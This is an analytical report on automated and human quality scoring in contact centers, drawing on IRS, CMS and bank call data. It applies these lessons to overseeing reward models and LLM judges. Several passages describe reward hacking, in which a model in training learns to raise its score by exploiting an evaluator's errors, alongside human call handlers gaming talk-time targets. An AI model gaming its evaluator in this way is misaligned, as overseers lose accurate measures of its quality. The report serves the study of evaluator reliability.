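# Automated quality scoring in contact centers and its lessons for overseeing learned evaluators of conversational AI

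## How contact centers score calls and how learned evaluators score AI

A contact center is the part of a company or public agency that answers customers by telephone, chat or email. Most centers check quality by scoring some of the conversations. For decades, an auditor, often a supervisor or a member of a separate quality team, listened to a call and filled in a form with a list of questions about it. Many centers now have software that fills in the form for every call. Some of the conversations it scores are between a customer and a conversational AI system, with no employee involved. Google Cloud sells one tool that scores both kinds, and advertises it as a way to go from scoring about 1% of conversations to scoring all of them.

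Contact centers call their employees "agents", a word that now also refers to AI systems. To avoid confusion, this report calls the employees "call handlers" and uses "AI agent" for software that serves customers and may act on their accounts.

AI developers similarly cannot read the millions of answers that a chatbot produces, so they train or prompt a second model, called a learned evaluator, to score them. They may show the scores on a dashboard, use them to choose which version of a system customers get, or use them to train the system. In both fields, someone has to keep the scores accurate while people have reason to raise them or models are trained to do so. Contact centers have been doing this for longer.

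### The monthly routine

Russell (2016), writing for the trade site ICMI, recalls that supervisors at first listened to live calls and filled in a checklist, so they had no recording to play back to the call handler. In the early 2000s, some centers moved to recordings. Their auditors picked calls by hand and spent much of their time searching for the right type.

Call scoring is easiest to see in full at public agencies, because they publish their rules. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the US health insurance program for older people, hires contractors to answer questions from doctors and hospitals. CMS's *Updates to Pub. 100-09, Chapter 6 Beneficiary and Provider Communications Manual* (2023) requires these contractors to record incoming calls and tell callers they are being recorded. Each month, the contractors score five calls per call handler, drawn at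 random so that the sample covers different days, weeks and auditors. Every auditor uses the same official scorecard, with a chart that explains how to score each item, and enters the results by the tenth of the following month. Trainees' scores do not count for the first 30 days after their classroom training. At least 93% of all the calls a contractor monitors in a quarter must score "Yes" on knowledge, customer skills and privacy.

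Contact centers ordinarily monitor five calls per agent a month. Russell gives the same figure and puts it at under 1% of calls. Robinson's *Most Contact Centres Monitor Less Than Six Calls Per Agent Every Month* reports a 2013 webinar poll with 115 responses, in which 67% of centers monitored six calls or fewer per call handler and 14% monitored eleven or more.

Before a contact center can score calls, it needs a scorecard. *Monitor Quality* (Beres, 2012), a US government guide, recommends choosing the criteria that make an interaction successful, defining measurable attributes for each, and then deciding how much each criterion counts toward the total. If a proper greeting earns as many points as a correct answer, a polite call with a wrong answer can outscore a curt call with the right one, even when every auditor applies the form faithfully.

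Auditors also read the same question differently, so centers hold calibration sessions, meetings in which auditors score the same calls and settle their differences. In the session Beres describes in the companion guide, *Call Calibration* (2012), the team gets five or six recordings in advance and meets for at least an hour. Everyone scores the calls on the same form, then explains why they took off points. A new team might aim for total scores within five points of each other and narrow the gap over later sessions. Beres warns teams against making a decision just because everyone is tired of the discussion. CMS requires such a session every month. When it asks contractors for calls to discuss nationally, it prefers calls that auditors will disagree about to perfect ones.

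### What five calls can show

Suppose a perfect auditor who scored all of a call handler's calls would pass 80% of them. An auditor who samples only a few will usually get a different figure. The standard error measures the typical size of that gap. For a pass rate p and a sample of n calls, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p at 0.8, the standard error is about 18 percentage points for five calls, from √(0.16/5), and about 1.8 points for 500 calls.

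Eighteen points is a lot when the result affects someone's job. With no change in how they work, this call handler gets five passes out of five in about 33% of months and three or fewer in about 26%. A manager who praises the first result and counsels after the second is mostly reacting to chance. Monthly targets make this problem worse. LHCC's *Member Provider Call Audit and Quality Criteria*, the policy of a health plan in Louisiana, requires each call handler to average 90% or higher every month. On five pass-or-fail calls, only a perfect sample meets that target, so someone whose true rate is 95% would miss it in about 23% of months. Real scorecards usually award points item by item, so monthly averages vary less than this, though chance still affects them.

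Scoring five calls per call handler gives a much more precise estimate for the center as a whole than for any one handler. With a hundred handlers, the sample is 500 calls, and the center's average has a standard error of roughly 1.8 points. CMS applies its 93% standard to pooled calls of this kind, which is the safer use of a small sample.

Scoring every call removes most of this noise but does not reduce bias. If five calls are under 1% of the total, as Russell says, a call handler takes more than 500 a month. Software that scores them all makes each handler's average about as precise as the center's average used to be. IBM was early in building such software.

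If a scorer, human or machine, wrongly fails one good call in ten and never passes a bad one, our call handler's true rate of 80% will be measured as about 72%, however many calls are scored. On a sample of five calls, nobody would notice this eight-point error, because the random noise is more than twice as large. On 500 calls, the standard error is only about 2 points, so the figure looks trustworthy even though the true rate lies well outside the confidence interval. If the wrongly failed calls also cluster on certain handlers, such as those whose accents the transcription software handles badly, the ranking of handlers will be wrong too.

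Human auditors have different biases, some of which cancel out when a contact center averages scores across the team. A single program that scores all the calls applies the same bias to each one, so averaging doesn't cancel it.

### Measuring whether two auditors agree

A center rarely knows the true score of a call. What it can check cheaply is whether two auditors give the same one. The obvious measure is the share of calls on which they agree, and it tends to flatter them. Imagine two auditors who each score the same 100 calls and each pass 90:

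| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 83 | 7 | 90 |
| **A fails** | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

A and B agree on 86 calls, but two people who pass nearly everything will agree on most calls regardless of what they hear. B failed only three of the ten calls that A failed.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement using the formula (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives the usual way to calculate Pe, which is based on how often each rater gives each score. Both auditors pass 90% of calls, so by chance they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of calls and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, for a total of 82%. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Since 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the auditors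 achieved about a fifth of the possible agreement beyond chance.

Researchers often attach words to these numbers. On the common scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopedic study, uses the scale but describes its categories as arbitrary. The definition of chance is also a choice. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* describes an alternative in which each rater tosses a fair coin, so chance agreement is always 50%. By that definition our two auditors score 0.72, which moves their agreement from "fair" to "substantial" for the same calls. The table of counts is more useful than either number, but of the two, Cohen's version seems better for contact centers, since failed calls are rare and are the ones that lead to coaching or discipline. However, when almost every call passes, a few disagreements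 can bring Cohen's kappa close to zero.

Kappa also measures only agreement. Beres wants teams to calibrate until it does not matter who scored the call, but a team can do that and still share a mistaken reading of the scorecard.

### Reward models and LLM judges

Learned evaluators come in two main kinds. A reward model gets its standards from examples of human judgment. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask human labelers which one is better. They then take a language model, replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the model until the answers that labelers preferred tend to get the higher numbers. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

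P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When the two scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a labeler prefers A. That chance rises to about 88% if A's score is 2 points higher. Training raises the probability that the formula assigns to the labelers' actual choices.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score changes no prediction, so a reward model's score of 3 means nothing by itself. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can give the same answer quite different scores. A developer who replaces one with the other cannot compare last month's average with this month's without running both models on some of the same answers.

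Developers then use the reward model to train the chatbot, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The chatbot answers many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the chatbot moves far from its starting point, because the labelers compared fairly ordinary answers and the reward model's scores for strange ones are extrapolations.

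An LLM judge needs no training of its own. A developer gives a large language model a conversation and a set of written criteria, called a rubric, and instructs it to score the conversation against the rubric. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) prints a complete example, though its judge scores answers to managers' questions about call data, not customer calls themselves. The prompt tells the model to act as an impartial judge and rely only on the text provided. It asks for a 0 or 1 on whether the response is valid, another on whether it answers the question, and a completeness score from 1 to 7. Under the prompt's rules, an error message is invalid, an invalid response cannot count as answering the question, and irrelevant detail does not raise the completeness score.

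In contact centers, the rubric is often the old scorecard. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes giving a language model the call transcript and a question such as "Did the agent greet the customer?" The model returns yes or no, a confidence from 0 to 100, and coaching notes on what went well and what to improve. The three researchers work at Observe.AI, which sells software for contact centers, and say that human auditors traditionally reviewed under 5% of calls.

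For oversight, the practical difference between a reward model and a judge is where the scoring standard is stored. A reward model's standard is spread through its weights, and changing it takes new labels and new training. A judge's standard depends on both its rubric and how the underlying language model interprets it. The standard looks easier to inspect because the rubric is in plain language, and a manager can edit the rubric in a minute. But when the vendor updates the model, the same rubric can start to give different scores.

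### Monitoring, pay and training

How people use a score affects how long it stays accurate. The lowest-stakes use is monitoring, where managers use the score to track how an operation is doing and nobody's pay depends on it. The IRS, the US tax agency, deliberately separates monitoring from evaluating individual employees. It records all calls, and under its *Accounts Management Guide for Managers* (2026), central reviewers complete at least four reviews a month for each certified employee, across phone calls and paper cases. Those reviews count toward the employee's evaluation. A separate national sample measures the quality of the whole operation, and managers may not use it to evaluate anyone.

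The separation removes one reason to distort the national figures, but not every reason. Call handlers do not know which sample a call will be in, and habits they form for one sample will show up in the other.

When an IRS employee's average score drops, the manager must counsel them. If the employee is no longer "fully successful" overall, the manager also seeks advice on a formal improvement plan and may request up to twelve extra reviews a month for up to 60 days. Even sixteen reviews of calls scored pass or fail would leave a standard error of 10 percentage points at a true pass rate of 80%. A manager who thinks a reviewer marked an error wrongly can contest it at two levels. Under the IRS's *Embedded Quality (EQ) Program for Accounts Management* (2023), a contested error counts in an appraisal only if it survives the challenge.

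Mayilvaghanan and colleagues write that scores directly influence pay and promotion. *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (Christl, 2023) describes companies using recorded data to rate, rank and discipline workers. *Making Call Center Jobs Better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020) reports a survey of 2,100 members of a US union. About 70% felt that their employers used monitoring data mainly to discipline them, and around 30% agreed that it helped to develop their skills. The union sent out the survey, and the responses cover about 5% of the workforce it represents at the main employers, so discontented workers may be overrepresented. Still, workers who expect to be punished for low scores have a strong motive to keep their scores up, and they can do that in ways other than improving service.

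Training is the most demanding use of a learned evaluator. A call handler gets a handful of scores a month, long after the calls, and is also influenced by habit, conscience and how upset the customer sounds. A model in training may get millions of scores, and each batch changes the model directly. The training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, whether they score well because they are good or because the evaluator is wrong about them. AI researchers call the second case reward hacking.

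Scores can also be used for selection, an easily overlooked use that falls between setting pay and training a model. A company that runs an AI agent may never retrain the underlying model, but may write twenty versions of the agent's instructions and deploy the one that the judge scores highest. Because the company selects for a high score, part of the winning version's lead will, on average, come from the judge's mistakes.

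### A correspondence to test

The main parts of contact center scoring seem to have counterparts in the evaluation of conversational AI. The AI agent corresponds to the call handler, the rubric to the scorecard, and the human labeler whose judgments shape a reward model roughly to the auditor. If the match holds, AI developers could use contact centers' decades of experience. The three pairs are not equally close, though, so the match is better treated as a hypothesis.

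Of the counterparts between the two fields, the contact center's scorecard and the AI evaluator's rubric are the most alike. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), three trained people and several LLM judges scored 242 conversations with AI voice agents in retail and telecoms, using the same rubric definitions. People and LLMs can therefore use the same rubric, whether or not they interpret it the same way. The contact center's auditor and the AI labeler are less alike. An auditor checks one call against a company's list and can debate it with colleagues later, while a labeler often just picks the better of two answers.

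The analogy is most doubtful between call handlers and AI agents. CMS ensures that every call handler has a copy of the scorecard, so a handler can read it to work out how to game it. A model in training usually has no copy and finds what scores well by trial and error, over far more attempts. It also does not get tired or resent its manager, and it cannot appeal a score. A lesson from contact centers should therefore be applied to AI only where its cause is present in both settings. Calibration sessions, for example, work by getting people to talk through a disputed call. They could help a team of labelers, but a reward model cannot take part in one, and the nearest equivalent is to correct the labels and retrain it.

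Both fields have long had three problems. Scorers disagree with each other and with their own earlier scores. Those judged by the score find ways to raise it without improving quality, which is called gaming. The meaning of a score can also change over time while the quality of the conversations stays the same, which is called calibration drift. These problems are hard to tell apart from the scores alone. When a center's pass rate climbs from 80% to 88% in a year, the calls may have improved, the call handlers may have learned what the scorecard rewards, or the auditors may have become more lenient, and the monthly report looks the same in each case.

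## How far human auditors disagree and how their standards drift

To work out which of these has happened, a center needs to know how far it can trust its auditors. So does anyone testing scoring software, because the usual test compares the software's scores with human ones. When the human score is wrong and the software's is right, the test counts the difference as the software's mistake.

The clearest evidence comes from US government phone lines. Inspectors general, who audit federal agencies, sometimes listen to calls that agency staff have already scored, and they publish their findings. Below, "reviewers" are the agency staff who score calls, and "inspectors" are the people who check their work.

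### Scoring the same calls twice

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the IRS. TIGTA's *The Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division's Toll-Free Call Site Accuracy Rate* (2005) covers an IRS phone line for charities, pension plans and government bodies. IRS reviewers scored a sample of calls live between November 2004 and January 2005 and found 32 wrong or incomplete answers. TIGTA inspectors then scored recordings of the same calls and found five more.

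TIGTA puts the gap between the two error rates at 6.1 percentage points, which overstates it because the rates cover different numbers of calls. The reviewers found errors in 32 of 149 calls, while the inspectors found them in 37 of the 134 calls for which they had recordings. If all 32 errors were among those 134 calls, as the count of five extra errors implies, the gap is 3.7 points. TIGTA could not determine why the reviewers missed the five, but it suspected the cause was that they listened live. A reviewer on a live call cannot replay an answer or stop to look up a tax rule, and has many other items to score.

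By 2018, IRS reviewers were working from recordings, and they still missed errors. For TIGTA's *Telephone Performance Measures Do Not Provide an Accurate Assessment of Service* (2019), inspectors rescored random samples of calls and disagreed with the reviewers' accuracy scores on eight of 111 calls about tax law and five of 116 about taxpayers' accounts. In all thirteen, the inspectors thought the reviewer had missed a call handler's mistake.

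Most of these calls contained no mistake, so the reviewers could miss many of the mistakes and still reach 93% and 96% agreement with the inspectors. For that fiscal year, the IRS reported error rates of 4.6% on tax law calls and 3.9% on account calls. If those rates held in the samples and the inspectors were always right, about 11.8% of the tax law calls contained an error, and the reviewers caught roughly two in five of those. The table shows the same calculation for each set of calls.

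| Calls | Number rescored | Extra errors | Agreement | Share of errors the reviewers caught | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-exempt line, 2004–05 | 134 | 5 | 96% | 86% | 0.90 |
| Taxpayers' accounts, 2018 | 116 | 5 | 96% | about 48% | about 0.62 |
| Tax law, 2018 | 111 | 8 | 93% | about 39% | about 0.53 |

Agreement is almost the same in the first two rows, but reviewers did much better in the first because errors were common on that line and the reviewers found most of them.

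These figures are rough. TIGTA's 90% confidence interval for the share of mis-scored tax law calls runs from about 4% to 12.5%, and inspectors looking for missed errors may be stricter than a neutral second listener. The disagreement still matters for automated scoring. Out of 1,000 tax law calls, the inspectors would mark about 118 as wrong and the reviewers 46. If software were checked against the reviewers, a program that marked all 118 would seem to raise 72 false alarms, while one that overlooked the same 72 calls as the reviewers would get a perfect result.

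Some of the 2018 disagreement was about the rules rather than what anyone heard. The IRS gave its reviewers a flowchart that allowed them to charge an accuracy error only if they definitely knew the mistake would affect the taxpayer. TIGTA wanted the IRS to drop the flowchart. It pointed out that a refund by direct deposit generally arrives within 21 days, while a paper check can take nine weeks, and that someone waiting for the money might take out a loan or sell belongings. Listening more carefully would not settle this disagreement, because somebody has to decide whether a possible harm counts.

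Inspectors can't always rescore calls. The Social Security Administration (SSA) reported that its phone line got 95.4% of payment questions right in fiscal year 1999, just above its 95% goal. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Performance Measure Survey of the Percent of 800-Number Calls Handled Accurately* (2001) explains that inspectors gave up trying to check that figure because only one person monitored each sampled call, the agency recorded none of the calls, and monitors wrote up the details only when they heard an error. The inspectors recommended keeping notes on every call. SSA refused, arguing that a monitor who had judged a call correct would write a summary to support that judgment, so a third party would learn nothing from it. That argument seems right, and it applies to any scorer that writes its own justification, including an LLM judge. The two sides agreed that inspectors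 would listen in on 100 calls alongside the monitors at the next review.

### Facts and judgments

Some scorecard questions ask for a fact, such as whether the call handler gave the closing script. Others ask for a judgment, such as whether the handler "took ownership" of the problem. Auditors should agree more on the facts. Suppose every call has a true ownership level from 0 to 10, and one auditor passes calls above 5 while another passes calls above 6. Even if both hear every call perfectly, they will disagree on those between 5 and 6, which is a tenth of all calls if calls are spread evenly over the scale. With the closing script, nearly every call would be at 0 or 10, so it hardly matters where each auditor sets the cutoff. They will disagree mainly when one of them mishears or stops paying attention.

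The 2005 audit fits this. Inspectors confirmed the reviewers' scores on every improper disclosure of taxpayer information. They agreed with the reviewers 99.32% of the time, or all but one in 148 calls, on whether call handlers had identified themselves properly. They agreed about 96% of the time on whether the answer was right, which takes knowledge of tax law and a judgment about what counts as a complete answer. This is a weak test, though, because agreement on identification is bound to be high if nearly every handler gives a name and ID number.

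A better test comes from krisenchat, a German text service for young people in crisis. In *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025), four psychologists from the service's suicide prevention unit each read the same 100 transcripts and answered sixteen yes-or-no questions about risk factors for each one. They rated the danger to the person seeking help, not the counselor's work, so their results may not carry over to call scoring. But the task has the same form as a scorecard.

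The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of raters. Raters agreed perfectly on whether the person was hearing voices (alpha 1.00) and less on hopelessness (0.62), which a reader has to infer. That difference is expected, but alpha was 0.92 for social withdrawal, which also sounds like a judgment. Perhaps young people in a chat write outright that they have stopped seeing their friends. If so, agreement depends on whether the person states the evidence explicitly, and a question's wording is only a rough guide to that.

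The answers also add up to a risk level. Alpha was 0.91 for low risk, 0.67 for moderate, 0.63 for high and 0.76 for very high. Some of this comes from the scale itself, since a person in one of the middle levels can be moved up or down by a small difference in scoring, while someone at either end can move only one way. It is still uncomfortable that specialists agreed best about the people in least danger. (The study also reports an alpha of −0.02 for the total scores. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because the risk levels are calculated from those totals.)

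Thomas and colleagues settled each question by majority vote among four specialists and counted a two–two tie as "no". The answer key they used to grade a language model therefore omits any warning sign that only two specialists saw. Any center that combines several auditors' scores into one reference score has to make a similar choice, which will make the reference stricter or more lenient.

A single scoring item can also mix fact and judgment. TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026) provides an example, though it did not compare two scores of the same calls and so gives no rate of disagreement. In a sample of 200 recordings from 2025, inspectors found 22 calls that dropped, that the call handler disconnected, or that never reached the promised department. Two listeners will rarely disagree that a call ended early, but they could more easily disagree about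 whether the handler was to blame. IRS managers said the cause could be the phone system, human error or a handler who hung up on purpose.

The practical danger for a center is that a high average can hide frequent disagreement on individual questions. Suppose a scorecard has eight factual questions on which auditors agree 99% of the time, and two that call for judgment about how the customer was treated, on which they agree only 75% of the time. Overall agreement would still be 94%.

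Few scoring questions depend more on the rater's judgment than questions about empathy. *Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Empathy* (Sanjeewa, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) is closer to call scoring than the krisenchat study is, because its raters scored the counselors. Two people with long experience of helpline work scored 57 calls to an Australian suicide helpline, and short segments of each, so that a model could learn which vocal features go with empathy. Only six of the calls got scores from both raters.

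Six calls are too few to say much. With that number, a rank correlation between two raters must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Rank correlation also ignores harshness. If one rater scores every call two points lower than a colleague, they still rank the calls in the same order, so the correlation is perfect. The study also reports high internal consistency for each rater, but this only means that one person's answers to related questions fit together.

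The resulting model was poor at telling high from low empathy, with its best version scoring 0.617 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sanjeewa and colleagues think this may be partly because empathy is hard to rate. The model did worse when they added a third rater, who was from a different culture and had no training in psychology. That analysis also added calls from counselors who were not women, so the new rater may not be the cause. The paper also describes 497 segments as low in empathy in one place and high in another.

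### How a standard moves

The disagreements described so far are between people scoring at about the same time. Standards can also shift from one year to the next, most easily when someone changes the rules.

In the 1980s, the IRS measured accuracy by placing test calls to its own staff. *Tax Administration* (1990), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the 1989 results. GAO scored 577 test calls itself and found an accuracy rate of 67.2%, while the IRS found 62.8% for all 14,876, so outside auditors are not always harsher. But GAO objected to a revision of the scoring criteria that had produced a higher rate for the IRS without improving the answers callers received.

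The IRS also relaxed a rule during the 2018 audit. Since 2006, it had required call handlers to check that callers understood what they had heard, or to ask whether all their questions had been answered. Inspectors found that handlers did not always do so in 35 of the 116 account calls. The new rule let handlers skip the check if the caller clearly understood, so some of those 35 calls would presumably pass under it.

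A new scoring method, like a new rule, can change reported accuracy even when service stays the same. In 134 calls to the IRS's tax-exempt line, reviewers who used recordings found five errors that live listening had missed. Switching from live listening to recordings would therefore have cut the reported accuracy on those calls from 76% to 72%. The IRS made that switch in October 2005.

The same line had already changed its scoring system a year earlier. It reported 90.4% quality for fiscal year 2004, introduced the new system that October, and reported 78.5% accuracy for November to January. The new system may explain much of the drop. But calls had also grown longer, averaging 10.3 minutes in the first four months of the new fiscal year, up from 7.1 a year before, so the questions may have become harder. Because both changes happened together, the two percentages can't show how much of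 the drop came from each.

Individual auditors can also grow harsher or more lenient without noticing, and unlike a rule change, this drift leaves no record. A mediocre call sounds fine after a run of terrible ones. A new auditor may follow the scorecard strictly at first, then start forgiving slips that seem harmless or catching problems that a beginner would miss. Appeals could make the whole team more lenient. An IRS employee's manager can contest an error that a reviewer marks, but nobody has a reason to contest an undeserved pass, so reviewers seldom hear when they are too lenient. In 2018 the inspectors found only missed errors, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove that appeals were the cause.

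Checking auditors against each other won't reveal drift if they all drift together. Programs that grade exam essays year after year can detect it by mixing papers from earlier years, with known scores, into the graders' current work. Contact centers can do the same with calls. Suppose the center whose pass rate climbed from 80% to 88% takes 200 of last year's calls, of which 160 passed, and has today's auditors score them again without seeing the old scores. If 172 now pass, the standard has loosened by about six points, and better service can explain only about two points of the eight-point rise.

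Scoring the same calls twice is also more precise than comparing two different samples. If 14 of the 200 calls went from fail to pass and two went the other way, the standard error of the six-point change would be about 2 points. With two separate samples of 200 calls, it would be nearly 4, because the calls would differ. The anchor set, one remedy for drift in software, uses the same idea.

A contact center can check for drift by having current reviewers rescore old calls, but only if it has kept the recordings. The IRS keeps its recordings for 60 days, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). Unless it keeps some longer, it can't find out whether this year's reviewers would have given last year's calls the same scores.

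### What calibration sessions can and can't fix

Both helpline studies used meetings much like calibration sessions, but in different ways. The krisenchat raters first practiced together on other cases, then met between rating sessions to keep their standards from drifting, without changing the scores they had already given. In the Australian study, any differences in the ratings were reconciled at a weekly meeting attended by a clinical psychologist.

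The krisenchat approach is better for measuring how reliable the scores are. Once a meeting has replaced two different scores with an agreed one, the data no longer show the disagreement, though the call is as ambiguous as before. Neither study compared ratings made with and without the meetings, so it is unclear how much the meetings helped. A center could test this fairly cheaply by having its auditors score a batch of calls separately, meet to discuss them, and then score a new batch separately. If they agree more on the new calls, they have learned something that carries over. Agreement on the calls they have just discussed could simply mean that the junior auditors gave in.

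Staff may also not follow an organization's review procedures. When TIGTA told the IRS to make sure reviewers caught errors, the IRS replied that team leads, analysts and managers already conducted reviews and would continue them. TIGTA answered that staff had not been following those procedures.

A more serious objection is that auditors can come out of a session in full agreement and all be wrong. Something close to this happened in 2004 at 1-800-MEDICARE, CMS's public help line. The main contractor scored four calls per handler each month, and a subcontractor independently scored some more. In April, the subcontractor put accuracy at about 94%. That same month, consultants placed 49 test calls about Medicare's new drug discount card and drug benefit, using a written list of what a correct answer had to include. They found that handlers answered correctly between 39% and 69% of the time,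 depending on the question.

GAO's *Medicare* (2004) explains part of the gap. Under the company's checklist, a correct but incomplete answer could pass, and there were no specific criteria for accuracy. Two auditors could have agreed perfectly and passed the same misleading answers. The 94% isn't quite comparable with the test-call results, because it covered every topic and the test calls covered only new and confusing ones. But in July, GAO placed 420 calls of its own, asking six common questions 70 times each, and got accurate answers to 61%. Asked who could get a $600 credit for prescription drugs, handlers gave inaccurate answers in 55 of 70 calls, usually because they had not looked up a second script with information they needed.

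CMS objected that GAO had counted incomplete answers as inaccurate. GAO replied that its criteria included only the minimum a caller needed to avoid being misled. GAO has the better argument, at least for the $600 credit, where an incomplete answer could lead someone to give up money they were entitled to. But the dispute is again about what the standard should be, and it would never have come up in a calibration session that used the company's checklist.

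Software can also be consistent and wrong. The language model in the krisenchat study, Mixtral-8x7B, rated every transcript thirty times. With no examples in its instructions and the randomness turned off, its ratings of who was at high risk agreed perfectly, but it identified only 5% of the people the experts had placed in that group.

Agreement between auditors still matters. If they disagree, a call handler's score depends on who listened, which is unfair whatever the right answer is. A mistake that auditors share is also easier to correct than different mistakes by different auditors, because the center can rewrite one line of the scorecard instead of retraining each auditor. But the center needs evidence from outside the group to discover a shared mistake. GAO asked questions whose answers CMS had confirmed in advance. A center can similarly include in its calibration sessions some calls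 for which a specialist has already worked out the correct answer.

CMS increased outside checking. In August 2005, it told GAO that an independent contractor, which was already rescoring 200 calls, now also had to categorize the results and track trends. GAO found that by 2008, CMS had separate contracts for evaluating calls and running the line.

Confirmed answers can settle questions about tax rules and drug benefits, but not how much empathy a call contained. Customers are one of the few outside sources for judgments like that, and they often disagree with auditors. When surveys on the IRS's tax-exempt line asked callers whether their issue had been resolved, some said yes when the reviewer thought it had not been, and others the reverse.

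## How call handlers gamed talk-time and satisfaction targets

Call length is easy to set targets for because phone systems record it automatically, and customers and auditors don't dispute it, though they may disagree about whether the call went well. It is also easy to manipulate, since a call handler can shorten any call by hanging up.

### Calls under ten seconds

Throughout 1999, a small call center at an Israeli bank kept a record of every call. Most centers kept only averages for periods of up to an hour and erased the rest. In *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, Brown, Gans and colleagues (2005) studied the bank's records of about 450,000 callers who had asked to speak to a person. Between January and October, 7% of the calls that handlers answered lasted less than ten seconds, compared with 2% in November and December.

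The center's manager found that handlers were hanging up on customers to get extra rest, and the bank took steps in October to stop it. If the 2% in the last two months is the normal rate of wrong numbers and dropped lines, handlers hung up on callers about 14,000 times in ten months.

*Empirical Analysis of a Call Center* (Mandelbaum, Sakov and Zeltyn, 2001), a longer report on the same data, explains that the bank noticed the problem only after an unreasonable number of customers complained about being cut off. The average call length, which managers usually watch, had not revealed it.

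| Month in 1999 | Average call (seconds) | Calls under 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| February | 175 | 7.5% |
| April | 207 | 7.6% |
| July | 179 | 8.1% |
| November | 194 | 2.2% |
| December | 205 | 2.2% |

April had the highest average talk time of the year, even though its share of very short calls was more than three times December's. If handlers hang up on five more calls in every hundred, cutting each from about 200 seconds to about five, the average falls by only ten seconds. Other factors, such as the mix of questions customers asked, moved the monthly average by up to 30 seconds.

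A histogram, which counts the calls in each range of lengths, shows the hang-ups as a separate spike at its left edge. Call lengths usually follow a lognormal curve, with a single hump and a long tail of lengthy calls. A lognormal curve with the same mean and median as the bank's November and December calls would put only about 0.6% of calls under ten seconds.

One handler accounted for nearly a quarter of the center's very short calls from January to October, and about 28% of that handler's calls ended within ten seconds. In November, the same handler had four such calls out of 1,793. The handler's average talk time could still look normal, as in April, when it was above the center's average although more than a fifth of the handler's calls were very short.

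Brown and colleagues say that handlers elsewhere often hang up because their employers put too much weight on short calls or on the number of calls handled, and hanging up improves both figures. They don't say that a target caused the hang-ups at this bank. A talk-time target could have made the bank's worst offender look like a top performer. In July, when 36% of this handler's calls were very short, their average call was about 40 seconds shorter than the center's.

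### Avoiding work on a sales floor

In *Slammin’, Scammin’, Smokin’, and Leavin’*, Woodcock (2019) describes working undercover at a British call center that sold insurance. A coworker also hung up whenever a customer answered, but supervisors noticed that his records showed no time on calls and fired him in the middle of a shift. The Israeli bank had the data to do the same check. The coworker was avoiding work rather than gaming a target, since he could not sell anything by hanging up.

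Other tricks exploited how the center measured work. Each computer timed the fifteen-minute breaks, so workers came back briefly, logged in and out to reset the timer, and left again. Supervisors couldn't rely on the break totals because the same setting also covered meetings and training.

The supervisors got around rules too. They let workers who had met their sales targets go home early. This incentive worked so well that workers were logged in for only 79% of their paid time. The center's manager then banned anyone from leaving before the last half hour of their shift, so supervisors took successful sellers off the phones to play games and called it "training".

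Faking sales was much harder, because the insurance center recorded every successful sale and its quality team checked each one. Woodcock cites Kate Mulholland's study of an Irish call center where workers did fake sales. At the insurance center, workers talked about signing up friends who would cancel before the first payment, which would have produced a genuine recording. Checking every claimed success prevents the crudest cheating, but some successes can only be checked by waiting to see what the customer does next.

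### Why managers set targets

The managers' case for limiting talk time starts with the people waiting on hold. Suppose six handlers together take 100 calls an hour and the average call lasts 200 seconds. The calls fill 20,000 of the handlers' 21,600 available seconds. Erlang C, the most widely used queueing formula in call centers, gives an average wait of about six minutes. If the average call were ten seconds shorter, the wait would fall to about three. Real waits would be shorter than these because the formula ignores callers who give up. But when handlers are nearly always busy, slightly shorter calls still reduce waits a great deal.

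Handlers seem to respond to time limits. *Call center service times are lognormal. A Fokker–Planck description* (2018) models how handlers adjust to an ideal call length and a maximum. For most types of call in its data, only a small percentage ran past the maximum. Call lengths don't show whether the handlers had solved the problem before the call ended.

Managers also need some way to find out who is struggling or not trying. In Call Centre Helper's *The Real Reason Your Agents Are Cheating to Hit Targets*, the consultant James Lawther argues for dropping individual targets and incentives but keeping the measurements to find out what is wrong with the system. He offers no call center data, and his prediction that genuine improvement is the rarest response to a target seems too pessimistic as a general rule, given how much saving a few seconds per call can shorten a queue. But his proposal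 would have suited the Israeli bank, where individual records helped identify the hang-ups and a talk-time target would have rewarded them.

### A penalty for transferring calls

A handler under pressure to finish quickly can also pass the customer to someone else. Specialists often earn more, so transfers can be expensive, and customers dislike explaining a problem twice. But a transfer saves time when a specialist could help the customer sooner.

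*The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) describes a mid-size US bank that tried to get this balance right. Among handlers dealing with online banking login problems, some transferred about 4% of calls and others 37%. In April 2018, the bank introduced a new scorecard that affected bonuses and shift assignments. Over the next six months, the median transfer rate fell from 13.6% to 8.9%.

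On the scorecard's productivity measure, each call starts with 80 points (Hathaway 2022, ICMI). A handler earns up to 20 more by solving or transferring the problem in less than 85% of the average time for that kind of call, and loses 20 for a transfer. The monthly score is the average over all calls. Managers wanted handlers to pass on slow problems quickly and keep the easy ones.
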